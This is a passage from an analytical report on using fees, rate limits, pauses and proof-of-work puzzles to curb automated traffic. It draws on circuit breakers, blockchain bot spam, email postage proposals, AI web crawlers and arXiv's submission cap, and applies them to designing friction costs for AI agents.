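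On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the index reached the 7 percent threshold a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds within the first half hour, the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days. Its spokesperson said that investors had sped up the fall by trading early as the index approached the threshold.

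Investors had reasons to sell besides the circuit breaker. China's currency was weakening, and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. Prices continued to fall later in January, after the rule's suspension. The speed of the second fall on both days fits the magnet effect, but two days are too few to show how much of the fall the rule caused.

American circuit breakers worked more smoothly in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days, triggering a 15-minute trading pause each time, but it never reached the next threshold of 13 percent. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, and the second American threshold normally brings only another 15-minute pause. American traders therefore had less reason to panic after the first pause, though the two markets also differed in many other ways.

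The magnet effect depends on traders anticipating the pause. A program stuck retrying a failed call does not rush to finish before a circuit breaker stops it, but an agent that plans ahead might, and it could react within milliseconds as the signal approached the threshold. Pauses may therefore work best against stuck programs, which fees restrain least. For agents that plan ahead, it would help to make the threshold hard to predict or the pause too short to be worth avoiding.

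### Costs that an agent can ignore

A cap, delay or pause restrains an agent that would ignore a fee, but it may hold up an urgent message worth far more than any reasonable fee.

Suppose a hotel floods and its agent has to warn the agents of 2,000 guests. The table compares how different measures would affect this warning and a loop between agents that ignore cost.

| Measure | Loop that ignores cost | Flood warning |
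|---|---|---|
| Fee of 0.5 cents per message | Continues until the budget runs out | Costs $10, with no delay |
| Cap of 10 messages a second | Continues at up to 10 messages a second | Takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds |
| Batches once a second | Slows to one round of replies a second | Waits up to 1 second |
| 15-minute pause | Stops, but may resume afterwards | Waits up to 15 minutes |

The fee is best for the flood warning and worst for the loop. Batching delays the warning very little because all 2,000 messages can go out together, but it lets a loop grow from one batch to the next. The cap stops the loop from growing but makes the last guest wait more than three minutes. A token bucket with enough stored permits for 2,000 messages would remove that wait, but it would let a loop send 2,000 messages at once.

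Limits on cancellations need particular care, because withdrawing an order is sometimes the fastest way to stop a mistake. The Shanghai rules count cancellations towards the 300 messages a second that define high-frequency trading. But they also require trading systems to let people intervene in an emergency and withdraw orders quickly.

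## What do fees do to bots on blockchains?

Very small fees seem to have reduced bot spam on Base, a cheap blockchain network, without driving away much other traffic. On Ethereum, where fees are far higher, a growing share of trading has moved to cheaper networks, but bots competing for large profits have stayed. Blockchains are a useful test of friction costs because automated programs trade on them at high speed and usually pay for every attempt, even one that fails. The records are public, so researchers can count the failures.

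A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly and update in batches called blocks. The Ethereum blockchain adds a block about every 12 seconds. The sender of each transaction pays for gas, a measure of the computation it needs. The price per unit of gas is given in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. A simple payment uses 21,000 units, according to *Gas and fees*, a guide on Ethereum's website. At 12 gwei per unit, it costs 0.000252 ether, or about 50 cents if an ether is worth $2,000.

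Every sender also has to set a limit on the gas a transaction may use. If a faulty program gets stuck in a loop, it runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes and the sender loses the fee. The limit stops the loop, and the gas price only affects how much the sender loses. But the limit applies to each transaction separately, so it doesn't stop a bot from sending new ones.

Arbitrage bots send a great many transactions. If a token costs $1.00 on one exchange and $1.01 on another, a bot can buy it on the first and sell it on the second within one transaction. If a rival has already closed the price gap, the transaction achieves nothing, but the bot usually still pays the gas fee.

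### How Ethereum's fee responds to congestion

Senders on Ethereum used to bid against one another for space, and the winners paid what they had bid. On 5 August 2021, Ethereum replaced this system with one based on a proposal called EIP-1559, which Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, analysed. A formula now sets a base fee that everyone in a block has to pay. Each block has a target size, which is half its maximum. If the last block used G units of gas and the target is T, the base fee for the next block is

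new fee = old fee × (1 + (G − T) / 8T)

With a target of 30 million units, a full block of 60 million raises the base fee by 12.5 percent, a block of 45 million raises it by 6.25 percent, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5 percent. The network destroys the base fee, but senders can add a tip for the block's producer, which helps get their transactions included sooner.

Ten full blocks in a row multiply the fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, in two minutes. A hundred would multiply it by about 130,000 in twenty minutes, so blocks cannot stay full for long. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) found that users waited much less time for their transactions after EIP-1559 took effect.

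A runaway loop could still grow faster than the fee. If the earlier example loop, with 1.2 replies per message, ran at Moltbook's typical pace, each round of replies would become about 18 times as large in the time six full blocks take to double the fee. Ethereum's maximum block size, which caps total traffic, would limit the damage before the fee did. The fee mostly affects who gets the limited space.

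The fee formula responds to congestion, regardless of what the transactions do. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockspace Under Pressure* that when a network has spare capacity, the price can fall almost to zero, although its computers still have to process every transaction. At busy times, the price per unit of gas is the same for harmful and harmless transactions.

Congestion fees do little to prevent harm, as phishing shows. In a fraud called address poisoning, an attacker creates an address that begins and ends like one the victim has paid before. The attacker then makes a zero-value transfer appear in the victim's payment history, hoping the victim will copy the wrong address next time. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) linked about 3.8 million transactions on Ethereum to this fraud between September 2023 and July 2025. Ethereum was the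 most expensive of the three networks studied, but one successful theft can pay for a very large number of attempts.

### Bot floods on Solana

Bots twice brought down Solana, a fast blockchain with very low fees. On 14 September 2021 they rushed to buy a new token that went on sale at noon. The network stopped confirming blocks at 12:12, according to Jump Crypto (2021). Computers on the network ran out of memory and crashed, and it took 17 hours to restore service, according to the Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* (2021).

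On 30 April 2022, bots sent the Solana network six million transactions a second, about a hundred times the level of September 2021, and the network stopped for seven hours. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) attributes the surge to the sale of a digital collectible at a fixed price. The first request to arrive won, so each bot had reason to send a huge number of requests.

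Raising Solana's transaction fee might not have prevented the flood of six million transactions a second, because the network collected fees only on transactions that it carried out and included in a block. It could not include most of these, so they were free to send. A message fee for AI agents would have the same weakness if the recipient had to do a lot of work before collecting it.

The Solana Foundation announced three changes, including a new connection protocol and a priority fee. Unlike the old protocol, the new one would let computers slow down a sender. The fee would let users pay for faster processing, mainly when they were competing for the same item, so a rush for one collectible would not have to raise everyone's costs.

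The third change was a rate limit that is hard to evade by splitting one identity into many. Operators who help run Solana lock up money, called a stake. An operator with 0.5 percent of the total stake would be guaranteed at least 0.5 percent of the capacity for incoming transactions, and dividing that stake among a thousand accounts would not increase the guarantee.

Solana developed these measures together, so it is hard to say how much the fee contributed. Bots kept operating despite them. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* later estimated that they took 40 percent of Solana's capacity. MEV (maximal extractable value) is the profit from influencing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

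### Spam on Ethereum's cheaper networks

The networks Base, Optimism and Arbitrum process transactions separately and periodically record the results on Ethereum. An upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 made recording them much cheaper. Bots on these networks cannot see other people's transactions until those transactions enter a block, and Base and Optimism were producing a block every two seconds, so a rival has usually closed a price gap by the time a bot sees it.

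Many bots therefore search blindly, sending transactions that check prices on dozens of exchanges and trade only if they find a price gap. The practice predates the 2024 upgrade. *Quantifying MEV On Layer 2 Networks* (2023) describes it on Polygon, another low-fee network.

Flashbots, which develops auctions for trading bots, describes a bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for each successful trade. These attempts together used about 132 million units of gas, about 650 times what a simple trade of this kind needs. In Flashbots' example, the bot made 12 cents from the successful trade and paid 2 cents in fees for it.

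Those 12 cents probably did not cover the failures. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* that arbitrage bots on Base paid a median of 0.0047 gwei per unit of gas in early 2025. At that price, 132 million units would cost about $1.24 with ether at $2,000, so the bot must have earned much more from other trades or lost money.

Both analyses found that bots used more than half the capacity of Base and Optimism but paid a much smaller share of the fees.

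| Network | Source | Bots' share of gas | Bots' share of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Flashbots | 56% | 14% |
| Base | Solmaz and colleagues | 51% | 23% |
| Optimism | Flashbots | 57% | 9% |
| Optimism | Solmaz and colleagues | 55% | 17% |

Flashbots has a commercial interest in the problem, but Solmaz and colleagues at ETH Zurich found similar gas use. Their fee figures are higher, probably because they counted everything arbitrage bots sent, including successful trades. Flashbots counted only transactions that checked prices repeatedly and moved no tokens.

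A share of half is also close to the peak. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, which summarizes the research by Wang and colleagues, puts spam at around a quarter of gas used on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025.

The bots paid less per unit of gas mainly because some other users paid large tips. On Base, the average price was 0.021 gwei for bots and 0.071 for everyone else, but the medians were much closer, at 0.0047 and 0.0057.

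Adding capacity did not solve the problem. Flashbots found that Base's traffic grew from 15 to 26 million units of gas a second between November 2024 and February 2025, while non-spam traffic stayed at about 12 million. Wang and colleagues found that spam on Base grew 184-fold between the March 2024 upgrade and the peak in spam in June 2025, while other traffic grew 11-fold.

Other people bear some of the burden. Pahari and colleagues report that Base's full history takes up 9.0 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, although Base is eight years younger. Several companies that let people search blockchain records ended free access to their Base data feeds because of the chain's high traffic.

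### What happened when Base set a minimum fee

In December 2025, Base set a minimum for its base fee, partly to deter spam, and it raised the minimum four times by the end of February. The table gives the cost of a transaction using 200,000 units of gas, with ether at $2,000, excluding tips and the separate charge for recording data on Ethereum. Wang and colleagues compared average daily gas use before and after each change.

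| Date of step | Minimum cost | Change in spam | Change in other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December | 0.008 cents | −40% | +9% |
| 18 December | 0.02 cents | −55% | +19% |
| 23 January | 0.04 cents | +104% | −6% |
| 3 February | 0.08 cents | +48% | −6% |
| 20 February | 0.2 cents | −20% | −3% |

Spam's share of gas fell from 27 percent to around 10 percent over the whole period, and was mostly below 10 percent from March to June 2026. There is little sign that the fee drove away other users. Base still listed the same 0.2-cent minimum in its documentation and described it as affordable for legitimate use.

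The two increases in the middle of the table suggest that the fee was not the only influence on spam. Spam doubled after the January step, possibly because prices became more volatile and created more opportunities for arbitrage. A flat fee restrains bots less when they have more to gain, as in the earlier example of a crisis. Base's *Configuration Changelog* records another change on 4 February that made the base fee adjust more slowly to demand, which could also have affected spam. The comparisons cover only 9 to 36 days before and after each step, and there is no similar network without a minimum fee to compare with Base.

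An earlier cap on capacity was less selective. In June 2025, Base lowered its target block size from 70 million to 50 million units of gas. Spam fell by 34 percent over the next 30 days, but other traffic also fell, by 24 percent.

The evidence from Arbitrum is less encouraging. In January 2026 it doubled its minimum price from 0.01 to 0.02 gwei, four times the minimum that Base reached in February. Over the following 90 days, average spam was 23 percent lower than in the previous 90, but other traffic also fell by 16 percent, so spam fell by only about 8 percent relative to other traffic. Three short-lived bot programs produced 45 percent of Arbitrum's spam in February, so a few operators can have a large effect on these figures.

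In early 2025, bots used only 7 percent of the gas on Arbitrum, which had much less arbitrage traffic than Base. Solmaz and colleagues think Arbitrum's minimum fee helped limit this traffic, since Base and Optimism had none at the time. But other differences could also explain the gap. Arbitrum produced blocks about eight times as fast, processed transactions in order of arrival and had not expanded its capacity.

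### Why valuable races survive

A higher fee reduces the number of attempts in a race without necessarily ending it. Wang and colleagues model bots that keep adding attempts until the average attempt only breaks even. Suppose the opportunities in a block are worth V in total, each attempt costs c, and the network processes transactions in random order. The number of attempts is then

n = V/c − 1

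If the opportunities are worth $1, the model gives these results:

| Cost per attempt | Attempts | Total spent on fees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 999 | 99.9 cents |
| 1 cent | 99 | 99 cents |
| 10 cents | 9 | 90 cents |
| $1 | 0 | 0 |

When bots compete for a $1 prize, raising the fee per attempt from 0.1 cents to 1 cent removes 90 percent of the attempts, but the bots still spend nearly the whole dollar on fees. If the prize then grows to $10, the number of attempts returns to 999.

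Results from Base fit the prediction that blind searching roughly breaks even. Pahari and colleagues found that blind arbitrage bots there sent about 658 million transactions that changed nothing, alongside 8.5 million successful trades. After all fees, the bots lost a combined 28 ether, about $56,000 at $2,000 per ether. Only 23 percent made a profit, so many operators had evidently misjudged what their attempts were worth.

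Ethereum has far fewer failed attempts on its blockchain. Transactions that changed nothing made up 2.6 percent of the total there, compared with 24 percent on Optimism and 37 percent on Base. High fees are only part of the reason. Most successful arbitrage bots on Ethereum send their bids privately to firms that assemble blocks. These firms test the transactions first and include one only if it works and offers enough money. Losing bids cost the bots no gas and leave no public record, so the public count alone would overstate how much activity a fee had stopped.

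Bots can keep bidding for an arbitrage even at very high base fees because they subtract the base fee from their tips. Suppose an arbitrage is worth $100 and competition pushes the winner to pay $95 in total. If the base fee for the transaction rises from $1 to $20, the tip falls from $94 to $75. The winner still keeps $5, and the bidding ends only if the base fee exceeds $100.

The harder bidders compete, the more of their potential profit they give up. Arbitrum has auctioned priority access since April 2025. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* finds that competition in the auction was weak, so its main users relied on an intermediary called Kairos to keep more of the value, and Arbitrum received a smaller share. Pahari and colleagues estimate that bots on Ethereum had about 290,000 ether left after transaction fees. The bots may have paid some of that directly to the firms that assemble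 blocks.

Bots don't always compete by paying more, even when they can. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that they rarely used priority fees on five of Ethereum's cheaper networks. On the fastest networks, failed attempts clustered at the start of each block, which suggests that bots were racing to be first.

Instead of charging fees, sellers can sometimes remove the profit from buying first. The Solana Foundation noted that the collectible in the 2022 outage was sold at a fixed price rather than by Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. If the first buyer has to pay roughly what the item is worth, a bot gains little by sending a million requests. Similarly, a hotel with one underpriced room and a thousand interested AI agents could reduce excess messages more by auctioning the room than by charging a tenth of a cent per message.

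### Who moved to cheaper networks

High fees on Ethereum are hardest on people who trade small amounts, because the fee depends on the computation a trade uses, not its value. If ether is at $2,000 and gas, the unit of computation, is at 50 gwei, a trade that uses 200,000 gas has a $20 fee. That is 20 percent of a $100 trade but 0.02 percent of a $100,000 one.

Solmaz and colleagues write that congestion raised Ethereum's fees until small transactions were no longer worth making. Cheaper networks' share of trading on blockchain exchanges in the Ethereum system rose from 35 percent in early 2024 to 47 percent a year later. But fees on those networks fell sharply during that year, so traders may have moved because the alternatives improved. The figures also include trades by bots, so they don't show how many of the traders who moved were people.

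The size of a fee determines whether it drives out bots or people first. Base charged a fraction of a cent, which mattered most to bots that failed dozens of times for each success. Ethereum's fees can reach several dollars at busy times, which makes small purchases impractical but won't deter a bot that stands to make $100.

Spam on Base does not seem to have moved to Arbitrum when Base's minimum fee rose, since Arbitrum's spam fell over roughly the same months. This is weak evidence, because Arbitrum also raised its minimum fee during that time and bots could have moved to other networks. But a bot that left Base would have had to find new opportunities, because it can't exploit a price gap on Base from another network. AI agents would not face this obstacle if they moved a conversation to a private channel.

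### How far AI agents resemble these bots

Most arbitrage bots are simple programs. Solmaz and colleagues found one on Optimism that had sent the same instructions almost eight million times and made a trade in about one in a thousand attempts. A program like this does not take the fee into account before each attempt, but its operator can switch it off if its costs exceed its income. The fall in spam on Base could therefore have happened without any change in how the bots made decisions.

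The evidence from blockchains is therefore most relevant to operators who deliberately send huge numbers of cheap messages through AI agents. It is less relevant to an agent that gets stuck while its owner is asleep. We can also learn little from it about runaway dynamics, because a failed arbitrage attempt does not usually provoke a reply. An arbitrage bot's profit is also easy to calculate, while the value of one more message in a negotiation may be unclear even to the agent's owner.

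Some language-model agents trade on blockchains with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 of them that traded 12 tokens on Base for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each agent ran about once every 14 minutes, for a total of 7.5 million runs, which is far too slow to compete with bots that could attempt a trade in every block. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that its strongest causal evidence comes from comparing prompts before launch and that its evidence on herding and cascades is only observational. The trading therefore does not show how language-model agents respond to fees.

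Payments between agents are a poor measure of demand if someone else covers the fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) examined x402, a system that lets agents pay for data and computing. It counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44 million, on the Base blockchain over 280 days. About 21 percent were fictitious, and another 64 percent moved money within groups of linked accounts. The companies that process these payments cover the transaction fees, so anyone can make the system look busy almost for free.

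The average payment was 32 cents, so even a fee of 0.2 cents would have added less than 1 percent, but the same fee would triple the cost of a 0.1-cent payment. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, argues that frequent, cost-sensitive work by agents often becomes practical on networks with low fees. Flashbots warns that spam is already keeping fees high enough to price out very small payments between agents, and a minimum fee meant to stop the spam could do the same.

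## What happened when websites, email and arXiv charged or capped automated use?

Some websites have cut automated traffic sharply by making each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle. An earlier plan to make email senders' computers solve similar puzzles never came into general use, partly because spammers could make other people's computers do the work. The research repository arXiv capped submissions per person in October 2026, but total submissions still rose that month.

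### Postage for email

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer should do a small computation for each email. If each computation takes ten seconds, the delay hardly matters to someone who sends twenty emails a day, but it limits a computer to 8,640 a day, far fewer than spammers relied on sending.

Hashcash, the best-known version, uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of digits called a hash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a guessed number, and keeps changing the number until the hash of the combination starts with enough binary zeros. Finding a hash that starts with k zeros takes 2ᵏ guesses on average, or about a million for 20 zeros. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Unlike a fee, which goes to someone else, the computation benefits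 nobody.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. Spammers were charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged 0.1 cents and might do so again. About 3 in 100,000 spam emails led to a sale, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per email would spend $33 per sale. Some advertisers could afford that, since a mortgage enquiry was worth $50.

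A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and Laurie and Clayton assumed that it had to earn $2. If each email earned 0.1 cents, the computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day. To limit it to that number, the puzzle for each email would have to take 43.2 seconds.

Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, reducing spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would require limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, so the puzzle for each email would have to take 346 seconds.

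Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. To see how much senders differed, they examined one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per email | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spammer's daily limit per computer | 2,000 | 250 |
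| Computing time for 60 emails | 43 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Legitimate senders over the limit in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the limit in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The daily percentage in the first column allows for spammers buying computers that run up to four times as fast as other people's. The hourly limits affect more people because a hijacked computer can work all night, while many users switch theirs on shortly before they send their email. Most of the 13 percent could have sent everything by leaving their computers running, so the puzzle would mainly have delayed their email. But a business may not be able to wait hours to send its invoices.

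CircleID, a website about the internet industry, reports that Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable. A charge on AI agents could have a similar weakness. If an attacker hijacked other people's agents, the owners would pay the fee for each message.

### Cheaper postage for trusted senders

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that the amount of computation required could depend on the sender's record. They cited research showing that more than 95 percent of email from previously unseen internet addresses was spam or otherwise malicious. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender's computer works for 350 seconds on each email. After 14 emails in a row that the spam filter does not flag, the time falls to 10 seconds. If an email is flagged, the time returns to 350 seconds for the next 14.

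If the filter wrongly flags a fraction e of legitimate emails, an established sender's average cost in seconds is about

10(1 − e)¹⁴ + 350(1 − (1 − e)¹⁴)

When the filter flags 1 percent of legitimate emails, this gives 55 seconds per email, close to the 52 in Liu and Camp's simulation. Spammers spent 349 seconds per email when the filter caught 99 percent of their emails. A legitimate sender could still send about 1,570 emails a day at 55 seconds each.

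The scheme depends much more on avoiding false alarms than on catching every spam email. If the filter caught only half of the spam, spammers would still have to spend 350 seconds on almost every email, because they would hardly ever get 14 emails past it in a row. But if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of legitimate emails instead of 1 percent, the average time for a legitimate email would rise to 184 seconds. The owner of a hijacked computer would also have to spend the longer time on their own emails.

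Liu and Camp calculate that their more elaborate scheme would take an average of 13 seconds per email for a sender's first 525 emails, which is inconsistent with its shortest puzzle taking 50 seconds. Their simpler scheme supports their case better. It also gives spammers little reason to split their identity across several addresses, because every new address starts with the hardest puzzles.

Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed a related scheme that would require proof of work only for email that looked like spam. Both proposals need a filter to classify messages, unlike a flat charge.

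### Crawlers that hide who they are

Websites now face a similar problem with crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk, often to collect text for AI systems. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should not fetch, but crawlers can ignore it.

Heavy crawling can shut out human readers. *Cloudflare Protection for Sierra ILS* collects reports from libraries, including the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where the catalogue periodically became unavailable to students and staff. Open Fifth, a British company that hosts library catalogues, said some sites received over a million requests a week, of which only a few thousand were genuine.

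These crawlers were hard for libraries to block because they did not identify themselves and used internet addresses all over the world. Some sent their requests through home internet connections, which made them look like ordinary readers. *Blocking Koha Attacks with Anubis* (2025) describes a library that had been blocking individual addresses until nearly 1,000 bots made its catalogue very slow.

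A website operator who posts as Symbiote reported serving over a million requests to more than 500,000 IP addresses. Every request was labelled as coming from the same version of the Safari browser. The account is anonymous, but it matches what the libraries describe. Each address made about two requests on average, so a per-address rate limit strict enough to stop them would also have stopped ordinary readers.

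### Puzzles for browsers

That library installed Anubis, a free program that protects websites with a puzzle like Hashcash's. When a browser requests a page, Anubis first sends it a puzzle. The browser solves the puzzle and sends back the answer. Anubis checks the answer and issues a digital pass, which lets the browser open more pages without another puzzle until the pass expires.

Anubis therefore requires a puzzle for each identity rather than each page. A crawler using one address can solve a single puzzle and then fetch thousands of pages but, as a reply to Symbiote pointed out, one that spreads its requests over 500,000 addresses needs 500,000 passes. A rate limit per address, by contrast, rewards crawlers for spreading their requests.

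Even half a million puzzles may cost a crawler very little to solve. Suppose each takes 65,536 guesses on average, and the crawler's computer makes a million guesses a second. Solving all 500,000 would take about nine hours and cost 46 cents, at 5 cents an hour. An old phone that makes 20,000 guesses a second would need about three seconds to solve one. If the site made the puzzle 100 times harder, the crawler's bill would rise to only $46, but the phone's owner would wait five and a half minutes.

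Laurie and Clayton found the same difficulty with email. They noted that a puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast computer of the time could take more than an hour on a handheld Palm Pilot. Puzzles that depend on memory instead of processor speed narrow this gap, but any puzzle still burdens a reader in a hurry more than a crawler that can wait.

Anubis has nevertheless cut traffic by 60 to 70 percent at the Finnish publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi, with no reports of blocked readers, according to a post in a forum discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*. OAPEN, a library of open-access books, also uses Anubis. The related Directory of Open Access Books (DOAB) uses a filter from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. According to the discussion's summary, the filter almost eliminated the errors visitors saw when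 the directory was overloaded.

These figures come from website operators, not from companies selling protection. None of the sites had a comparison group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Request counts also don't show how many of the requests that stopped were useful, or whether the crawlers got the same books and articles elsewhere.

Since the puzzle takes so little computation, it probably worked mainly because many crawlers did not try to solve it. A simple program that downloads pages cannot run the code that a browser runs, but crawler operators can get around this by controlling a real browser. Codeberg, which hosts software projects, posted in 2025 that some crawlers seemed to have learned to solve the puzzle, according to the headline of moelf's *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*. AI agents that already work through a browser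 would also solve it easily. The puzzle may therefore protect sites less as crawlers improve.

### Charging crawlers by the page

Some websites would prefer crawlers to pay with money. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced a service called pay-per-crawl, which works as follows:

1. The site's owner decides which crawlers to admit free, which to charge and which to block, and sets a price per request.
2. A crawler that asks for a page without offering to pay receives the price and the standard web error code 402, "Payment Required".
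3. If the crawler accepts the price, it repeats its request with an offer to pay.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced the x402 protocol the same year. It uses the same error code, but the agent doesn't need an account with the site. The site responds with its price and where to send the money. The agent signs a digital payment and attaches it to a second request. The site, or a payment company acting for it, checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the agent receives the page or service.

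Both systems require payment before delivering anything, so an agent that runs out of money has to stop buying. But at a cent per page, a loop of 15,000 requests, like the accounting agent's, would cost only $150.

Pay-per-crawl can bill only crawlers that identify themselves, so a site still needs a way to detect and block those disguised as ordinary readers. Without good detection, disguised crawlers would avoid the fee and gain an advantage over the ones that pay it.

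The number of x402 payments is also weak evidence that charging restrains traffic, because most of the payments counted on Base were fictitious or moved money between linked accounts.

Cloudflare says a working market for web content has not emerged, and it blames Google. Websites depend on Google's crawler to appear in search results, so they can hardly block it. Google therefore has little reason to pay for pages it already gets free, while its rivals would have to pay. Cloudflare would gain if more sites charged for access, but Britain's competition regulator has raised a similar concern about Google's advantage.

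A price per page could also burden small users more than large ones. At a cent per page, a graduate student studying 200,000 news articles would have to pay $2,000, an amount a large AI company might not notice. The fee would deter the student first, even though the student's requests might strain the site no more than the company's.

### Useful visitors turned away

Blocking can also disrupt a publisher's own services. Ian Mulvany, who writes about academic publishing, says that when a hosting provider turned on Cloudflare's bot protection, it blocked almost anything that looked like machine-to-machine traffic, including some internal systems. It also interfered with the system that recognises subscribers by their internet addresses and with links that take library users to articles. This was difficult for both staff and customers to deal with. He says his experience of Cloudflare's other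 tools has been very positive.

Sites can exempt useful programs, as OAPEN does for search engines, scholarly indexes and research tools. But a site's operators can exempt only the programs they know about, which favours established companies over a new search engine, a small developer or a volunteer archiving pages before they disappear. According to the description of *Anubis*, some search engines will probably stop listing a site that installs it, which can make the site harder for people to find.

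Human readers can lose access too. A puzzle that needs JavaScript, the language that runs programs inside a web page, excludes people who turn JavaScript off or use a simple text browser. Anubis ties its pass to an internet address, so someone on a train may have to solve a new puzzle whenever their connection changes. Because of heavy bot traffic, eScholarship, the University of California's research repository, had been making visitors complete CAPTCHAs more and more often. These tests, meant to tell people from bots, can be a particular obstacle for people with poor eyesight. eScholarship began a trial of Cloudflare partly to spare readers this effort.

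The absence of complaints at Journal.fi and Edition.fi is encouraging, but it does not show that nobody lost access. Readers who give up after waiting for a puzzle may never complain, and those who cannot get past it may be unable to find the contact page. Operators could learn more by testing their sites on old phones and with screen readers.

The fall in traffic has also caused a problem for journals that report visitor numbers when they apply for funding. A journal that installs Anubis may appear to have lost most of its readers, and its figures are no longer comparable with those of a journal that lets bots in and counts them as visits.

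A growing number of automated requests come from agents looking something up for a person. LibLynx, which sells usage-tracking and access software to publishers, argues that these visits are valuable and that publishers need to identify a bot's purpose before managing it. LibLynx has a commercial interest in this view, but a bot's purpose does matter. A researcher's agent that opens thirty papers to answer a question may look much like a crawler collecting them for training.

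### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet its standards. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the cap as a "stopgap" while arXiv improved its moderation tools and worked out new rules. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many most people could submit, and moderators restricted the few who submitted far more. AI tools have weakened that natural limit. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions.

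Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv had already restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and threatened a one-year ban for submitting careless AI-written work.

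Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1 percent, though both months had 22 weekdays.

Limiting how many papers each person can submit does not limit the total number of submissions. Suppose 27,000 people each submit one paper in a month, 2,000 submit two and 1,000 submit nine, for a total of 40,000 papers from 30,000 people. If everyone obeys a monthly limit of two and nothing else changes, the total falls to 33,000. But the same 30,000 people could submit up to 60,000 papers within the limit, and new submitters would raise that maximum further.

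Co-authors can also get around the limit by sharing submissions, a form of identity splitting that needs no false accounts. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expected large collaborations to take turns. In the example, if the 1,000 heaviest submitters passed their extra 7,000 papers to co-authors who had not reached the limit, the total would stay at 40,000.

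One month of data is too little to tell how well the cap works. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October's total would have been about 41,500. The actual number was slightly higher, but ordinary variation could easily explain the difference. October may also usually be busier than September. The total might have been even higher without the cap, and authors who reached their limit may have postponed papers until November.

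A rush of early submissions is unlikely to have distorted this comparison the way early trading did for the French transaction tax, because arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect. A better test would compare the number of papers per submitter before and after the cap, and check whether people who had often submitted more than two began to appear as co-authors on papers submitted by others.

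The cap may also delay good research. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties how much science arXiv can publish to how much time its volunteers have. Someone using AI tools and an automated laboratory might finish several sound projects in a month, and rejected submissions also count towards the limit. A researcher with a third paper can wait, ask a co-author to submit it or post it elsewhere, so the cap may not keep the work from readers for long.

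The total number of submissions is a poor measure of the cap's success, because arXiv's stated aim was to share moderators' time more fairly. If the cap mainly stopped people who sent many weak papers, the moderators' work could become easier even as the total grew. If those people found co-authors to submit for them, the moderators would have just as much to read and more names to track. arXiv could distinguish these outcomes by measuring rejections, support tickets and how long good papers wait.

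## How would a friction cost for AI agents have to be designed?

Someone has to collect a friction cost, but nobody sees all the traffic between AI agents. The service that receives a message is in the best position to charge for spam. A runaway loop can pass through many services, so stopping it takes a marketplace or network operator that can see the traffic across them. Free allowances and limits fail unless the collector can tell which agents have the same owner.

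### Where to collect it

| Point of collection | What the collector can see | How an operator could avoid the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text its own models read and write, and the customer's account | Run an open model on its own computers, or use a simple script |
| Communication protocol | Messages that pass through a gateway | Use another protocol or a direct connection |
| Payment system | Who paid whom, and how much | Negotiate without paying, or combine many payments into one |
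| Receiving service | Every request it receives | Use services that don't charge, or hijack a paying customer's agent |

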